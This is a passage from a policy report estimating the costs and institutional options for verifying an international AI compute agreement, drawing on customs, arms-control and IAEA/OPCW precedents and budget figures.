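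Smugglers also get around both systems by going through the country with the weakest controls. The new US rule requires licenses for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might pass them on. If that works, smugglers will probably look for another country. The rule allows the US government to add countries to the list and to punish those that tolerate evasion, but each addition means more licenses to review. Close allies' controls on chip-making equipment also still don't fully match American ones, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2025 Annual Report*.

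Host countries can do some of this work themselves. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. B would want both records when looking for hidden sites.

A compute treaty would still need customs officers and export controls to keep untracked new chips out of hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten propose a presumption against any transfer of chips to places outside the control system. The cost of verification therefore comes on top of existing border budgets. Some of the work overlaps, since customs officers and treaty inspectors can use the same import declaration.

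### What happened when Europe pooled its borders

The European Union has been a customs union since 1968. Goods from outside go through customs once, at the first member's border they reach, and can then move freely to the rest. Each member's customs service does the checking and keeps a quarter of the duties it collects to cover the cost. This avoids a lot of repeated inspection. For example, a container that lands in Rotterdam on its way to Austria doesn't need another customs check in Germany.

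Each EU member also relies on customs officers it doesn't control. In 2017 the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, concluded that British customs had for years let importers declare Chinese clothes and shoes at implausibly low values, which cost the EU nearly €2 billion in duties. Other members had tightened their checks, and the fraudulent trade moved to British ports, even though many of the goods were bound for other countries. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the United Kingdom had failed to meet its obligations.

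When EU countries pooled their markets, weak entry points became more attractive, because goods that passed one lax border could reach the whole market. Members already had common rules and risk criteria but applied them unevenly. In 2023 the European Commission proposed a central customs authority and a shared data system so that officials could see risks across the whole union instead of one country at a time.

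States that pool compute verification could run into the same problem. If they accept one another's chip counts without checking them, a developer that wants to cheat will put its data center in the member with the most careless inspectors. Sending in inspectors from other members or a central body could reduce the risk, but the states would lose some of the savings from pooling. Outside inspectors are needed more here than in the EU, which could at least demand the missing duties from the United Kingdom afterwards, because nobody can compensate the other members once a developer has trained and copied a dangerous model.

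## Who could do the inspecting, and what existing inspectorates cost

B could send its own staff to inspect A's data center, or A and B could set up a new agency. They could also give the job to an existing body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), trust each other's national institutes, or hire private auditors. All of these inspectors would use much the same cameras, seals and network taps, but the choice of inspector affects whether B believes the findings, how many of A's secrets outsiders see, and how soon the work can begin.

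In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which a state or an international agency checks the activity itself, from indirect verification, in which it relies on another institution, usually a regulator in the inspected country. They expect verifiers to prefer direct checks because they give more reliable information, and inspected parties to prefer indirect ones because they keep the most valuable secrets inside the country.

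### Inspectors from the other side

In party-on-party inspection, each party employs the people who check the other's data center. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* reports that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

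At A's data center, B's inspectors could check every vehicle for chips, test a random sample of the 20,000 listed chips, and choose which stretches of recorded traffic to recompute. If a result didn't match, they would report it to their own government, which would raise it with A.

This arrangement suits two rivals because B trusts its own staff and no other country has to approve anything. Each side also has some leverage, since A loses its access to B's sites if it shuts B's inspectors out. But A will treat the inspectors as potential spies and show them as little as it can. At Votkinsk, the inspectors could do their job from the gate, whereas B's inspectors need to know what the chips inside are doing. Other countries have little reason to believe B if it accuses A of cheating. And as more countries join, the number of pairs that have to inspect each other grows quickly.

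### An agency that works for all the parties

If a treaty agency does the inspecting, A sends its declaration to the agency's secretariat instead of to B. The agency chooses a site, sends a team of several nationalities, and tells the members whether the declaration is accurate, without sharing the confidential details. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague works roughly like this and has about 100 inspectors.

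Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, says such an agency would need access and credibility. Its staff would have to know where the biggest data centers are and be able to look inside them. He thinks credibility would come from rigorous procedures, professional norms and a highly international staff.

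An agency can lose its access suddenly. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had stopped all inspections and other field work in Iran in February because of the military conflict. Shortly before the statement, it carried out one routine inspection, at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Brundage points out that hardly anybody doubted the agency's main conclusions about Iran, and that this did not prevent the bombing. Even with a very good AI inspectorate, its members would still have to decide what to do about a violation.

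Politics can also stop an agency from inspecting at all. Many treaties let a member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states have historically not used this right when the suspected state had a powerful ally.

A new agency would need a treaty, a headquarters and trained staff before its first inspection. A and B could save time by asking the IAEA to do the inspecting, since it already has all three. The IAEA has taken on extra work before, when it agreed to monitor the limits Iran accepted in the 2015 nuclear deal, in addition to its ordinary checks there.

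Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses, without taking a position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". She credits much of the agency's success to comparing what the state reports with what inspectors find and what others publish or pass on. An agency could do the same for chips by comparing A's inventory with its inspectors' count and the manufacturers' sales records, then investigating any differences.

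But the IAEA's inspectors are experts in uranium and plutonium. The agency would have to hire other specialists to judge whether a traffic log shows a training run, and it already complains of a growing workload and tight budgets. Andersson Sundén and colleagues oppose giving it the job and want a new organization. They seem right about checking how chips are used. Counting chips is much closer to what the IAEA does now, so A and B could reasonably ask it to start with that while they set up a more specialized organization.

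### National institutes and private auditors

Under mutual recognition, A's own AI institute inspects and certifies A's data center, and B accepts the certificate. B's main task is then to check the institute, and Harack and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In jurisdictional certification, an international body judges whether a state has written the agreed standards into its laws, as already happens in aviation, shipping and finance. In peer certification, states send groups of experts to examine one another's compliance. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, works this way.

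This is the easiest option for A to accept, because its secrets stay with its own officials. Some of the institutes already exist, although they are small. Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in December 2025 and gave it A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, according to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*. The institute advises the government and has no explicit mandate to verify anything, so even under this option Australia would need new laws before the institute could certify a data center.

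The weakness is that A's institute answers to A's government, which could order it to issue a false certificate. Mutual recognition therefore makes more sense between allies, who could accept one another's chip counts and save their own inspectors for countries they distrust. They would still have to guard against careless checking like that which the EU found at British ports.

Private auditors could work for a treaty body that accredits several firms and picks one at random for each visit. The firm would test A's chips, compare them with the inventory, and send its report to both sides. Firms can pay market salaries and hire quickly, which is hard for public agencies. But their independence is doubtful. A firm that A pays has a reason to please A, and one that wants AI companies as clients may be lenient with them even if somebody else pays. A's government could also threaten the firm's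 local staff or its license to operate.

Auditors would be most useful for routine work such as checking inventories at commercial sites, with government or agency inspectors repeating a random sample of their visits. B probably wouldn't rely on auditors alone to confirm that A's army hasn't trained a prohibited model.

### What earlier treaties chose

Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared these arrangements using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They separated cases in which the parties inspect each other from those in which inspectors work for an institution, either an existing one or one the treaty creates.

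Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and institutional inspectors 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring 8 to 9 times as often as the parties' own inspectors. Examples of remote monitoring include the IAEA's cameras and seals at nuclear sites, and the 337 monitoring facilities that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) uses to detect nuclear explosions.

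The percentages are consistent with 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones having institutional inspectors, out of 99 mechanisms in total. If so, the comparison of remote monitoring rests on only 21 mechanisms with institutional inspectors. Several of these may come from the same treaty, so they may not be 21 independent decisions. More than half of the multilateral mechanisms did without an institution, so having many members doesn't by itself force states to create one.

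These correlations can't show that having an agency causes more remote monitoring, because states may have chosen agencies for problems that already suited cameras and sensors. A seismometer can detect a nuclear test from another continent, but counting the warheads on a missile requires an on-site inspection. The percentages also don't measure how many violations the inspectors caught or how much they spent, and they exclude every treaty that states failed to agree on.

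Ten clauses in the database forbid interference with the other side's satellites and other national technical means, and seven forbid concealment. All seventeen are in bilateral treaties, and A and B could copy them. If A promised not to hide cooling equipment or substations from satellites, B could search for undeclared sites somewhat more easily at almost no cost, and a violation would itself be a warning. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend that a multilateral AI treaty also protect such monitoring, which would be new.

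### What the existing bodies spend

The table compares the available figures, and its last column divides cost by sites or inspections. All the costs except Votkinsk's come from the bodies' own documents. The Votkinsk cost is an illustration that multiplies the US export-control agency's $408,000 per enforcement position by the thirty inspectors who lived there.

| Inspectorate | Yearly cost | Inspectors | Sites | Inspections a year | Cost per site or inspection |
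|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | €172.4 million (2026, proposed) | no figure | over 1,300 (2024) | over 3,000 field activities (2024) | about €133,000 per site |
| IAEA, additional monitoring in Iran | €10.4 million (2025) | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| OPCW verification | €33.2 million (2026) | about 100 | no figure | 210 at industrial sites (2026) | about €158,000 per inspection |
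| CTBTO monitoring network | no figure | no figure | 337 facilities | continuous | no figure |
| INF inspectors at Votkinsk | $12 million (illustration) | 30 | 1 | continuous | $12 million per site |

The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025), a draft resolution, puts safeguards (the agency's checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons) at €172.4 million of a €439 million budget. The total is approximate because the resolution counts the part payable in dollars as if a dollar were worth a euro. The site and field activity counts come from the IAEA's summary of its work in 2024.

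These figures leave out part of what nuclear verification costs. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) explains that the regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, but that the agency relies heavily on donated money, equipment and expertise to develop new methods. The donors include the United States, China and Russia, which suggests that rivals can help pay for the same inspectorate. The owners of nuclear sites also do much of the basic work, because they have to count and measure their own material before the IAEA checks it.

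Monitoring one country closely is expensive. The IAEA put the cost of its additional monitoring in Iran at €10.4 million a year, equal to about 6% of its proposed worldwide safeguards budget. Donations covered €4.6 million of that. The Iran figure is probably a better guide to the cost of a compute agreement between rivals than the average of €133,000 per site, which includes many facilities that raise little concern.

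The OPCW's figures come from the decision that adopted its budget for 2026 and 2027 (OPCW, 2025). Its total budget for 2026 is €82.9 million, of which €33.2 million is for verification. Dividing the verification budget by the 210 planned industry inspections gives about €158,000 each. That is too high for a single industry visit, because the verification budget also covers inspections of chemical weapons and the places that make them. Dividing the total budget instead would give about €395,000 each, but that also includes international cooperation and administration.

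An extra inspection costs much less than the average one. In 2027 the OPCW plans 241 industry inspections, 31 more than in 2026, while its verification budget rises by about €960,000. Even if the entire increase pays for the extra inspections, each costs about €31,000, a fifth of the average. Most of the money therefore seems to go on keeping inspectors, laboratories and analysts available, however many inspections take place. The India (2025) statement to the OPCW's members notes that 241 was the normal number before the COVID-19 pandemic, so the organization is returning to a previous workload. An inspectorate that had to expand beyond its existing capacity would pay more for each extra inspection.

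### Why the cost per site does not carry over

Multiplying €133,000 by the number of large data centers would give far too low an estimate, mostly because nuclear inspectors don't stay on site. The IAEA carries out 3,000 field activities a year at 1,300 sites, which is 2.3 per site, or one about every five months. A's 20,000 chips could reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold in six days at full speed. If B's inspectors came only every five months, A would have time for about 27 prohibited runs between visits.

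NEI Magazine reports that IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites in 2023. With three shifts a day, the same number of days would keep one person on duty around the clock at about 13 data centers. The single guard post assumed for A's site costs $750,000 a year, roughly five times what the IAEA spends on an average site. The $750,000 doesn't cover the taps or the people who review the recomputed samples.

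Nuclear inspectors can leave a site between visits because enriching uranium is slow and leaves evidence. The international nuclear deal with Iran tried to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Brundage warns that the equivalent period in AI could be hours, minutes or seconds for some specific but important changes, though he says the most dangerous activities may take months. Inspectors would need continuous remote monitoring to catch anything a country could finish between visits.

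Andersson Sundén and colleagues identify three more reasons why arms control is an imperfect guide. One is dual use. The same AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas the nerve agent sarin has no civilian purpose, so an inspector who finds it has found a violation. Arms inspectors also face dual use, since uranium can fuel a reactor or a bomb, and OPCW inspectors regularly visit ordinary chemical plants. But they can send samples to a laboratory, whereas a data center's past work leaves nothing to sample unless somebody recorded it.

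AI also changes faster than chemical weapons. The inspection rules that came into force with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 still largely work, because chemical weapons have changed little. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so an agency would have to keep revising its procedures and retraining its staff. A good part of the cost of designing inspections, which is mostly a one-time cost for the nuclear and chemical bodies, would recur every year or two for an AI inspectorate.

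The remaining difference is pay. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. At IAEA and OPCW rates, salaries for 100 inspectors would cost $8–13 million a year. If each inspector earned $500,000, the total would be $50 million, which is more than the OPCW's verification budget.

Most inspectors wouldn't need to be senior AI engineers, though. Reading serial numbers, checking seals and guarding doors are ordinary skilled jobs. If 20 of the 100 inspectors earned $500,000 and the rest $130,000, salaries would come to about $20 million. Those 20 people would be hard to find and keep. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years of service, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. The same limit would force out about 14 of the 100 inspectors a year, even if nobody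 resigned early.

Secrecy could make recruitment even harder. Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors who see A's most sensitive data might have to accept a ban on working for any state or major AI company for several years afterwards. An engineer who could earn $500,000 a year in industry would lose up to $1.5 million in salary during a three-year ban, and somebody would presumably have to compensate them.

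### Three designs for an AI inspectorate

#### Monitoring first, with visits as a backup

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organization with three layers. It would mainly run a Global AI Monitoring Network, which would collect electricity data, semiconductor export records, cloud usage patterns, and information volunteered by companies. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and other sites when the data looked unusual or a member requested a visit. Certain anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government had to accuse another.

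The automatic trigger deals well with the problem of powerful allies, but it could become expensive. If the network checked 1,000 sites once a week and wrongly flagged 1% of the checks, it would raise 520 false alarms a year. If each led to an inspection at the OPCW's average of €158,000, the inspections would cost about €82 million a year, as much as the OPCW's entire budget. Analysts could settle many of the alarms without an inspection, but then someone at the agency would again have to decide whether to challenge a powerful state.

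The network would also work best at large sites, because electricity records are weak evidence for sites below about 10 megawatts. A company breaking the agreement won't volunteer information about the violation. The design would therefore do more to reduce visits to declared sites than to reduce the cost of searching for hidden ones.

#### Inspectors who stay

*Article VII* of MIRI's draft treaty, from If Anyone Builds It, would require continuous on-site verification at every declared cluster the treaty covers. An agency called the ISIA could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and mechanisms on the chips. Operators would declare their work, and the ISIA could rerun some of it at its own facility.

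If the agency found these methods inadequate, the operator would have to switch the chips off while inspectors confirmed that they stayed off. The agency could also limit the speed of the chips or of the connections between them, which would make it easier to tell permitted work from training. Both powers would shift costs from the agency to the inspected party, so A would have a strong reason to help the agency find an acceptable way to monitor its site.

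The draft would let the agency's technical secretariat update the methods, so inspectors could respond to new AI techniques without waiting for every member to approve an amendment. But A might hesitate to sign an agreement that lets officials add a more intrusive method later. Rerunning work at the agency's own facility would probably also cause a dispute, because A's code and data would have to leave its premises. Cankaya's three guarded clusters avoid that problem by staying on A's premises.

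Continuous presence at every site would be costly, particularly under the very low threshold of 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues propose in a later draft. *Article VII* allows for some savings by having the agency treat clusters according to how likely they are to be used for AI and how sensitive they are for national security. For example, a weather-forecasting center might need a camera and a yearly visit, while A's training cluster would have resident inspectors.

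#### A data center that neither side owns

Harack and colleagues would put the most sensitive checks in a neutral data center. A third country or an international institution would control it, and both sides would monitor it. Normally, nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. One side would send its records there, the other would supply software to test them, and the computers would report only whether the first side had complied. Each side could inspect the other's programs before they ran, and might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers if somebody attacked the site.

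Human assessors could help when the software wasn't enough. A would approve which parts of the data they saw, and they could send out a single bit for each judgment, compliant or not. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms, so the basic idea has been tried. But an inspector's memory can't be wiped like a computer's. Harack and colleagues also doubt that people would notice much in a huge training dataset that their tools had missed. They think human assessors would be more useful for smaller records, such as a plan for how a model will answer requests.

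The parties could go further and move some of their ordinary AI work to neutral sites. Inspectors would then have fewer buildings to watch, and the equipment for checking the work would be nearby. A would also risk losing any chips it kept there if it broke the agreement, which would give B some reassurance. But A would be trusting a foreign country with hardware worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Spreading the sites over several countries would at least prevent any one host from threatening a shutdown to demand concessions.

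Harack and colleagues say construction could start right away, but some of the security problems have no publicly known solution. They call the feasibility of neutral data centers a major crux for AI verification. They estimate that states can't verify rules about data-center computation today but probably could after five years of serious effort. They take no position on whether a permanent international institution should run the system, but they consider institutions most valuable when three or more states have to follow complicated procedures together. A and B might therefore manage without one at first.

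These designs could be combined. A monitoring network could be used to identify which sites to visit, resident inspectors could guard the few largest clusters, and a neutral data center could handle the records that neither side wants the other to see. The order in which A and B needed them would depend on what they had agreed to limit. If they capped only the number of chips, they could add the neutral data center later.

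### Where the diplomacy stands

States have not yet created an agency with the power to demand chip inventories. Krawec therefore rates the feasibility of such inventories as low for now, though the task itself is simple. Andersson Sundén and colleagues set aside whether the United States and China would ever agree to a treaty, and ask only how inspectors should work if they did.

The subject has nevertheless reached senior diplomats. On September 23, 2026, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting on AI and international security. Five days later, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a commentary on who could verify an agreement to slow AI development.

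The commentary argues for inspectors from countries without leading AI companies. Such a country has no company of its own to protect and less use for a rival's secrets. The commentary proposes Australia, which has some relevant experience. In 1996, the nuclear test ban negotiations required consensus, so a single country could block the treaty, and Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly instead. Australia now hosts 21 of the CTBTO's monitoring facilities, the third-highest number of any country.

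Australia is a US ally, and the Lowy Institute concedes that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to trust Australia equally. The institute therefore sees Australia as one contributor to a multilateral body. Countries without leading AI companies also have fewer engineers who have trained the largest models, so the most neutral inspectors may be the least able to recognize a clever violation. An agency could put American and Chinese specialists on the same teams as these inspectors.

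Some of the groundwork can begin before there is a treaty. Krawec recommends a public database of company announcements, research papers, patents and chip shipments, modeled on one the IAEA uses. Software gathers material for the IAEA's database twice a day, and each analyst spends between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries for a few countries. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without any government's consent.

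The Lowy Institute suggests voluntary trials in some of Australia's 160 data centers, for instance to test whether electricity use can reveal that a site is training a model. These trials would be especially useful for estimating costs because they could measure how many hours inspectors need, how often the equipment raises a false alarm, and how much work the data center loses. Allied countries could run them long before the United States and China reached any agreement, although volunteers are much easier to inspect than a government that is hiding something.

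## How the cost changes with the number of countries and the tasks they pool

A treaty agency that already works for A and B could take on another 28 countries without building a second headquarters or rewriting its software, but it would still have to check every new data center. A simple formula separates the costs that members can share from those that each newcomer adds:

yearly cost = *F* + *g* × countries + *s* × sites + *v* × compute + search cost

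The five kinds of cost set out at the start are a shared fixed cost *F*, a cost *g* for each member country, a cost *s* for each declared site, a cost *v* for each unit of compute, and a search cost, which has no simple multiplier.

### Two countries or thirty

For illustration, suppose *F* is $150 million a year, *g* is $1 million and *s* is $0.5 million, and ignore compute and search for now. The site figure, *s*, is lower than the $750,000 assumed for the guard post at A's data center, so it suits sites that inspectors monitor mostly from a distance.

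| | Two countries | Thirty countries |
|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | 300 | 330 |
| Shared fixed cost | $150 million | $150 million |
| Cost of countries | $2 million | $30 million |
| Cost of sites | $150 million | $165 million |
| Total | $302 million | $345 million |
| Cost per country | $151 million | $11.5 million |
| Cost per site | $1.01 million | $1.05 million |

The larger agreement looks 92% cheaper per country but slightly more expensive per site. The 28 additional countries have only 30 sites, because a few countries hold most of the world's AI compute. Adding them costs $43 million, or $1.43 million per new site, which raises the average cost per site. That average would have fallen if they had 56 or more sites.

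Cost per country is a poor measure of efficiency because it mainly reflects how many members could share the bill. If the 28 newcomers had no data centers, it would fall even further, to $11 million, although the agency would be inspecting nothing new. Cost per site would be more useful to the agency's manager, but it counts a university cluster the same as a giant training center.

A verifier might care more about the cost per unit of compute covered. Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China hold about 82% of the world's AI compute, or roughly 16.6 million of its 20.2 million H100-equivalents. If the other 28 countries held all the rest, covering them too would lower the cost from about $18 to $17 per H100-equivalent a year. The same expansion therefore makes verification much cheaper, slightly more expensive or slightly cheaper, depending on what the total cost is divided by.

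The cost per site still rises under two other assumptions. It would rise from $2.51 million to $2.55 million if each site cost $2 million before fixed costs, and from $0.67 million to $0.74 million if the fixed cost were only $50 million.

### Counting inspection links

Sharing an agency also reduces the number of inspection relationships, counting one for each host state that a country or agency checks. Suppose thirty countries sign an agreement, five of them host all the large data centers, and every country insists on checking every other host itself. The 25 countries without large data centers each check five hosts, which makes 125 relationships. The five hosts each check the other four, which adds 20, for a total of 145. If a shared agency checks the hosts for everyone, there are only five.

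In general, *n* parties checking *h* hosts directly need *h* × (*n* − 1) links. A and B alone need two, the same number that a shared agency would need, so two rivals save no links by creating an agency.

Much of the saving for larger groups is hypothetical because it assumes that every country would otherwise do its own checks. A country with no AI industry would not have trained inspectors and sent them abroad. If only the five hosts checked one another, there would be 20 links to replace instead of 145. The saving on fixed costs depends on the same assumption. Thirty separate systems at $150 million each would cost $4.5 billion a year, so sharing one would save $4.35 billion if every country would otherwise have built its own. If only the United States and China would have done so, the saving is $150 million.

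Even that could shrink, because rivals tend to keep their own analysts. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), whose author also led the RAND paper, notes that the IAEA relies on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret nuclear sites. Countries kept those agencies after the IAEA was founded. For the other 28 countries, the main benefit of pooling is getting findings they would otherwise have gone without, which may be well worth paying for but doesn't reduce anyone's spending.

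### Research that countries can share

Design work is the easiest cost to share. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a demonstration version of its gateway would take a small team of engineers a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts. If that means five engineers at $300,000 a year for four months, salaries would come to $500,000. A version that could withstand a rival state's engineers would cost far more. But even if it cost 100 times as much, or $50 million, spreading that over five years would add only $10 million a year to the shared fixed cost.

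Two rivals might still pay for much of this twice, because each would want hardware that its own engineers had designed. They could more easily share specifications and test results. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what AI can learn from arms control, cites as a precedent the international Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the nuclear test ban treaty's verification system. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, which could start as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

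Harack and colleagues expect research done now to lower both the cost of future agreements and the security worries about them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues include verification technology among seven areas where they want the US government to act, although they aren't sure that slowing AI development would do more good than harm. One of their tests for a policy is that it should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely. Verification research seems to pass because it needs little money and a tested tap would be useful to allies as well as rivals.

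### Equipment and limits on use

Taps, by contrast, go into individual buildings, so the parties need about the same number however many countries join the agreement. Their estimated cost runs from 0.01% of a data center's value for taps at its edge to 1.5% for taps deep inside.

The figures given earlier allow a rough estimate for the whole industry. At the current growth in sales, the chips in use have about 1.6 times the computing power of those sold in the past year. The stock is 20.2 million H100-equivalents, so sales in the past year would be about 12 million. At $46,500 per chip, the price for Colossus 1 including buildings, customers would have spent around $570 billion. Fitting taps to all new chips at that rate of sales would cost between $57 million and $8.6 billion a year. Fitting them to the whole existing stock would be a one-time cost of between $94 million and $14 billion.

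These ranges are upper estimates because they assume taps in every AI data center in the world, including small ones that an agreement might ignore. The spending figure is also approximate, since the price per unit of computing power varies between chips.

Edge taps would cost less than the $150 million fixed cost in the example, but deep taps could cost $8.6 billion, about 57 times the fixed cost. If the agreement needs deep taps, sharing a headquarters hardly affects the total. Buying the equipment together could save more, since a 10% discount would be worth $860 million. But a few large companies buy most of the world's AI hardware, so the parties could probably get most of that discount without recruiting many more countries.

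Restrictions on how data centers operate also impose costs that don't fall as more countries join. For example, an agreement could limit the speed of connections between chips to make large training runs harder. Scher and Thiergart expect the monitoring hardware to be cheap to develop because engineers can adapt existing technology. Well-chosen limits should hardly affect services that answer questions in text, but the parties might have to block image generation and other uses that move a lot of data, which would be expensive for data center owners. Badly chosen limits would also slow down ordinary services.

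### More compute and more small sites

Baker uses the same sampling arithmetic as the earlier chip counts to work out a yearly workload:

chips to examine each year = *R* × log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*)

*R* is the number of rounds of inspection a year, *p* is the desired chance of catching a violation, *M* is the number of chips needed for a violation, and *N* is the total number of chips. When *M* is a tiny part of *N*, doubling *N* doubles the sample.

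Inspectors would need to examine about 4,650 of the 20.2 million chips in each round to have a 90% chance of detecting a violation that uses 10,000 chips. Baker assumes that a violation would occupy the chips for a year, so one round a year is enough. But 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach A and B's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 12 days. Inspecting every 12 days would mean about 30 rounds and 140,000 chips a year, which is also Baker's rough estimate of the number of items that IAEA inspectors examine in yearly inventories.

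Baker argues that such costs needn't become a heavier burden, because the world economy would grow along with any enormous growth in chip production. His argument starts from a world that already has 2.5 billion AI chips, where many more would be hard to afford without a larger economy. Today's stock is less than a hundredth of that, so compute could grow faster than the economy for years.

Counting chips is cheap. At the earlier estimate of $6,000 in inspectors' time for 296 chips, examining 140,000 would cost about $2.8 million, plus travel. Recomputation is the larger concern because its cost also grows with total compute and it uses expensive chips.

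Lowering the threshold is likely to cost more than either. By the earlier counts, 335–1,325 data centers are above 10 megawatts, and 10,000–30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts. In the example with thirty countries, 10,000 declared sites at $0.5 million each would raise the total from $345 million to about $5.2 billion.

The $150 million that two rivals save by sharing one system would pay for visits to only 300 extra sites. Even the hypothetical $4.35 billion saved by replacing thirty systems would pay for visits to only 8,700, which is about the smallest increase in sites that those counts allow. Not all of these data centers contain AI chips, and a yearly visit to a small one might cost $50,000 instead of $500,000. But 10,000 such visits would cost $500 million, more than three times the shared fixed cost.

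Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train a large model across many distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. A verifier would then have to cover small sites as well as large ones. If this assumption is right, keeping the threshold high won't keep the number of sites low.

### What happened to the cost of nuclear inspections

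The IAEA has been adding countries and sites for more than half a century, so its records can partly test the formula. In 1970 it applied safeguards at 82 facilities in 32 states. By 2023 it covered 189 states and 724 facilities, plus 643 smaller locations. VCDNP's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023), a guide from a Vienna research center, reports that the safeguards budget grew with the number of states and facilities and became the agency's largest program in the late 1970s. The formula predicts such growth when *g* and *s* are substantial.

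More recent figures are harder to interpret. The table's site and field-check counts for 2012 and 2023 come from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy “Boom”* (2025), and those for 2018 come from World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. The remaining numbers come from the IAEA's yearly summaries for 2019, 2022 and 2023.

| Year | Regular safeguards budget | Additional contributions | Sites | Field checks | Days in the field |
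|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | no figure | no figure | 1,317 | 2,623 | no figure |
| 2018 | no figure | no figure | 1,314 | 3,011 | no figure |
| 2019 | €142.9 million | €20.2 million | no figure | 2,953 | 13,140 |
| 2022 | €152 million | €26 million | no figure | 2,975 | 14,066 |
| 2023 | €162 million | €28 million | 1,367 | 3,136 | no figure |

Between 2012 and 2023, the number of sites rose by 4% but field checks rose by 20%, so the average number of checks per site rose from 2.0 a year to 2.3. From 2019 to 2023, according to NTI, the safeguards budget rose by 12.5% while prices in the euro area rose by 17.6%, so the agency could buy about 4% less with its budget in 2023. These figures alone don't show that inspections became cheaper at scale, even though the workload rose and the real budget fell.

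But the budget mostly reflects what members are willing to pay. For years they have followed a policy of zero real growth, which allows little more than increases for inflation, and IAEA's *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* keeps to it. NTI reports that the agency spent its entire safeguards budget in 2023 and increasingly leaves posts unfilled. PNNL's *Evolution of Safeguards over Time*, an older study from an American government laboratory, projected that zero real growth would leave large gaps in resources. A flat budget could therefore mean greater efficiency, less thorough checking, or both.

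The records are even less useful for estimating the cost per unit of compute. World Nuclear News reports that the amount of nuclear material under safeguards rose by 24% between 2010 and 2018. AI compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, far faster than anything a nuclear inspectorate has had to keep up with.

### Cheap countries and expensive ones

The formula uses the same *g* for every country, but the IAEA's costs vary widely between countries. A state with little or no nuclear material can sign a Small Quantities Protocol, which sets aside most safeguards requirements, including inspections. For Iran, at the other extreme, NTI puts the yearly cost of the extra monitoring arrangements at €17.1 million, well above the IAEA's own figure of €10.4 million for 2025. NTI's figure includes €12.6 million from the regular budget, or 7.5% of the €167.7 million that the agency had for safeguards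 worldwide. One distrusted member can cost more to monitor than dozens of members with little to inspect, so the total cost depends at least as much on which countries join as on how many.

New members also cost more at first. NTI explains that a state's first nuclear power plant requires more preparation than another plant in an experienced country. An effective national system for tracking nuclear material reduces the IAEA's work, as does building new plants beside existing ones. A few companies sell most large reactors and offer only a few models, so the IAEA also doesn't have to design a new inspection for each reactor. AI data centers have the same advantage as long as most of them use a few kinds of chip. Each new generation of chips could take that advantage away, just as unfamiliar small reactors now require the IAEA to develop new methods.

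Trust can lower costs over time. Most IAEA members have accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. If the agency then finds no sign of undeclared nuclear activity and concludes that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, it can reduce its checks at declared sites. For example, inspectors may need to check a power plant's spent fuel once a year instead of every three months. NTI reports that 70 states were under this system, called "integrated safeguards", in 2023.

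The size of the saving is uncertain. A 2004 estimate, made when few states had qualified, was about 5% of all inspection days. In inspection records from 1980 to 2022, each additional state under integrated safeguards is associated with about 176 fewer inspection days a year. For 70 states, that would be about 12,300 days, which seems too large because it is nearly as many as inspectors spent in the field in 2022. In the same records, more remote monitoring is also associated with more inspection, the opposite of what the IAEA expects, so other changes are probably distorting the result.

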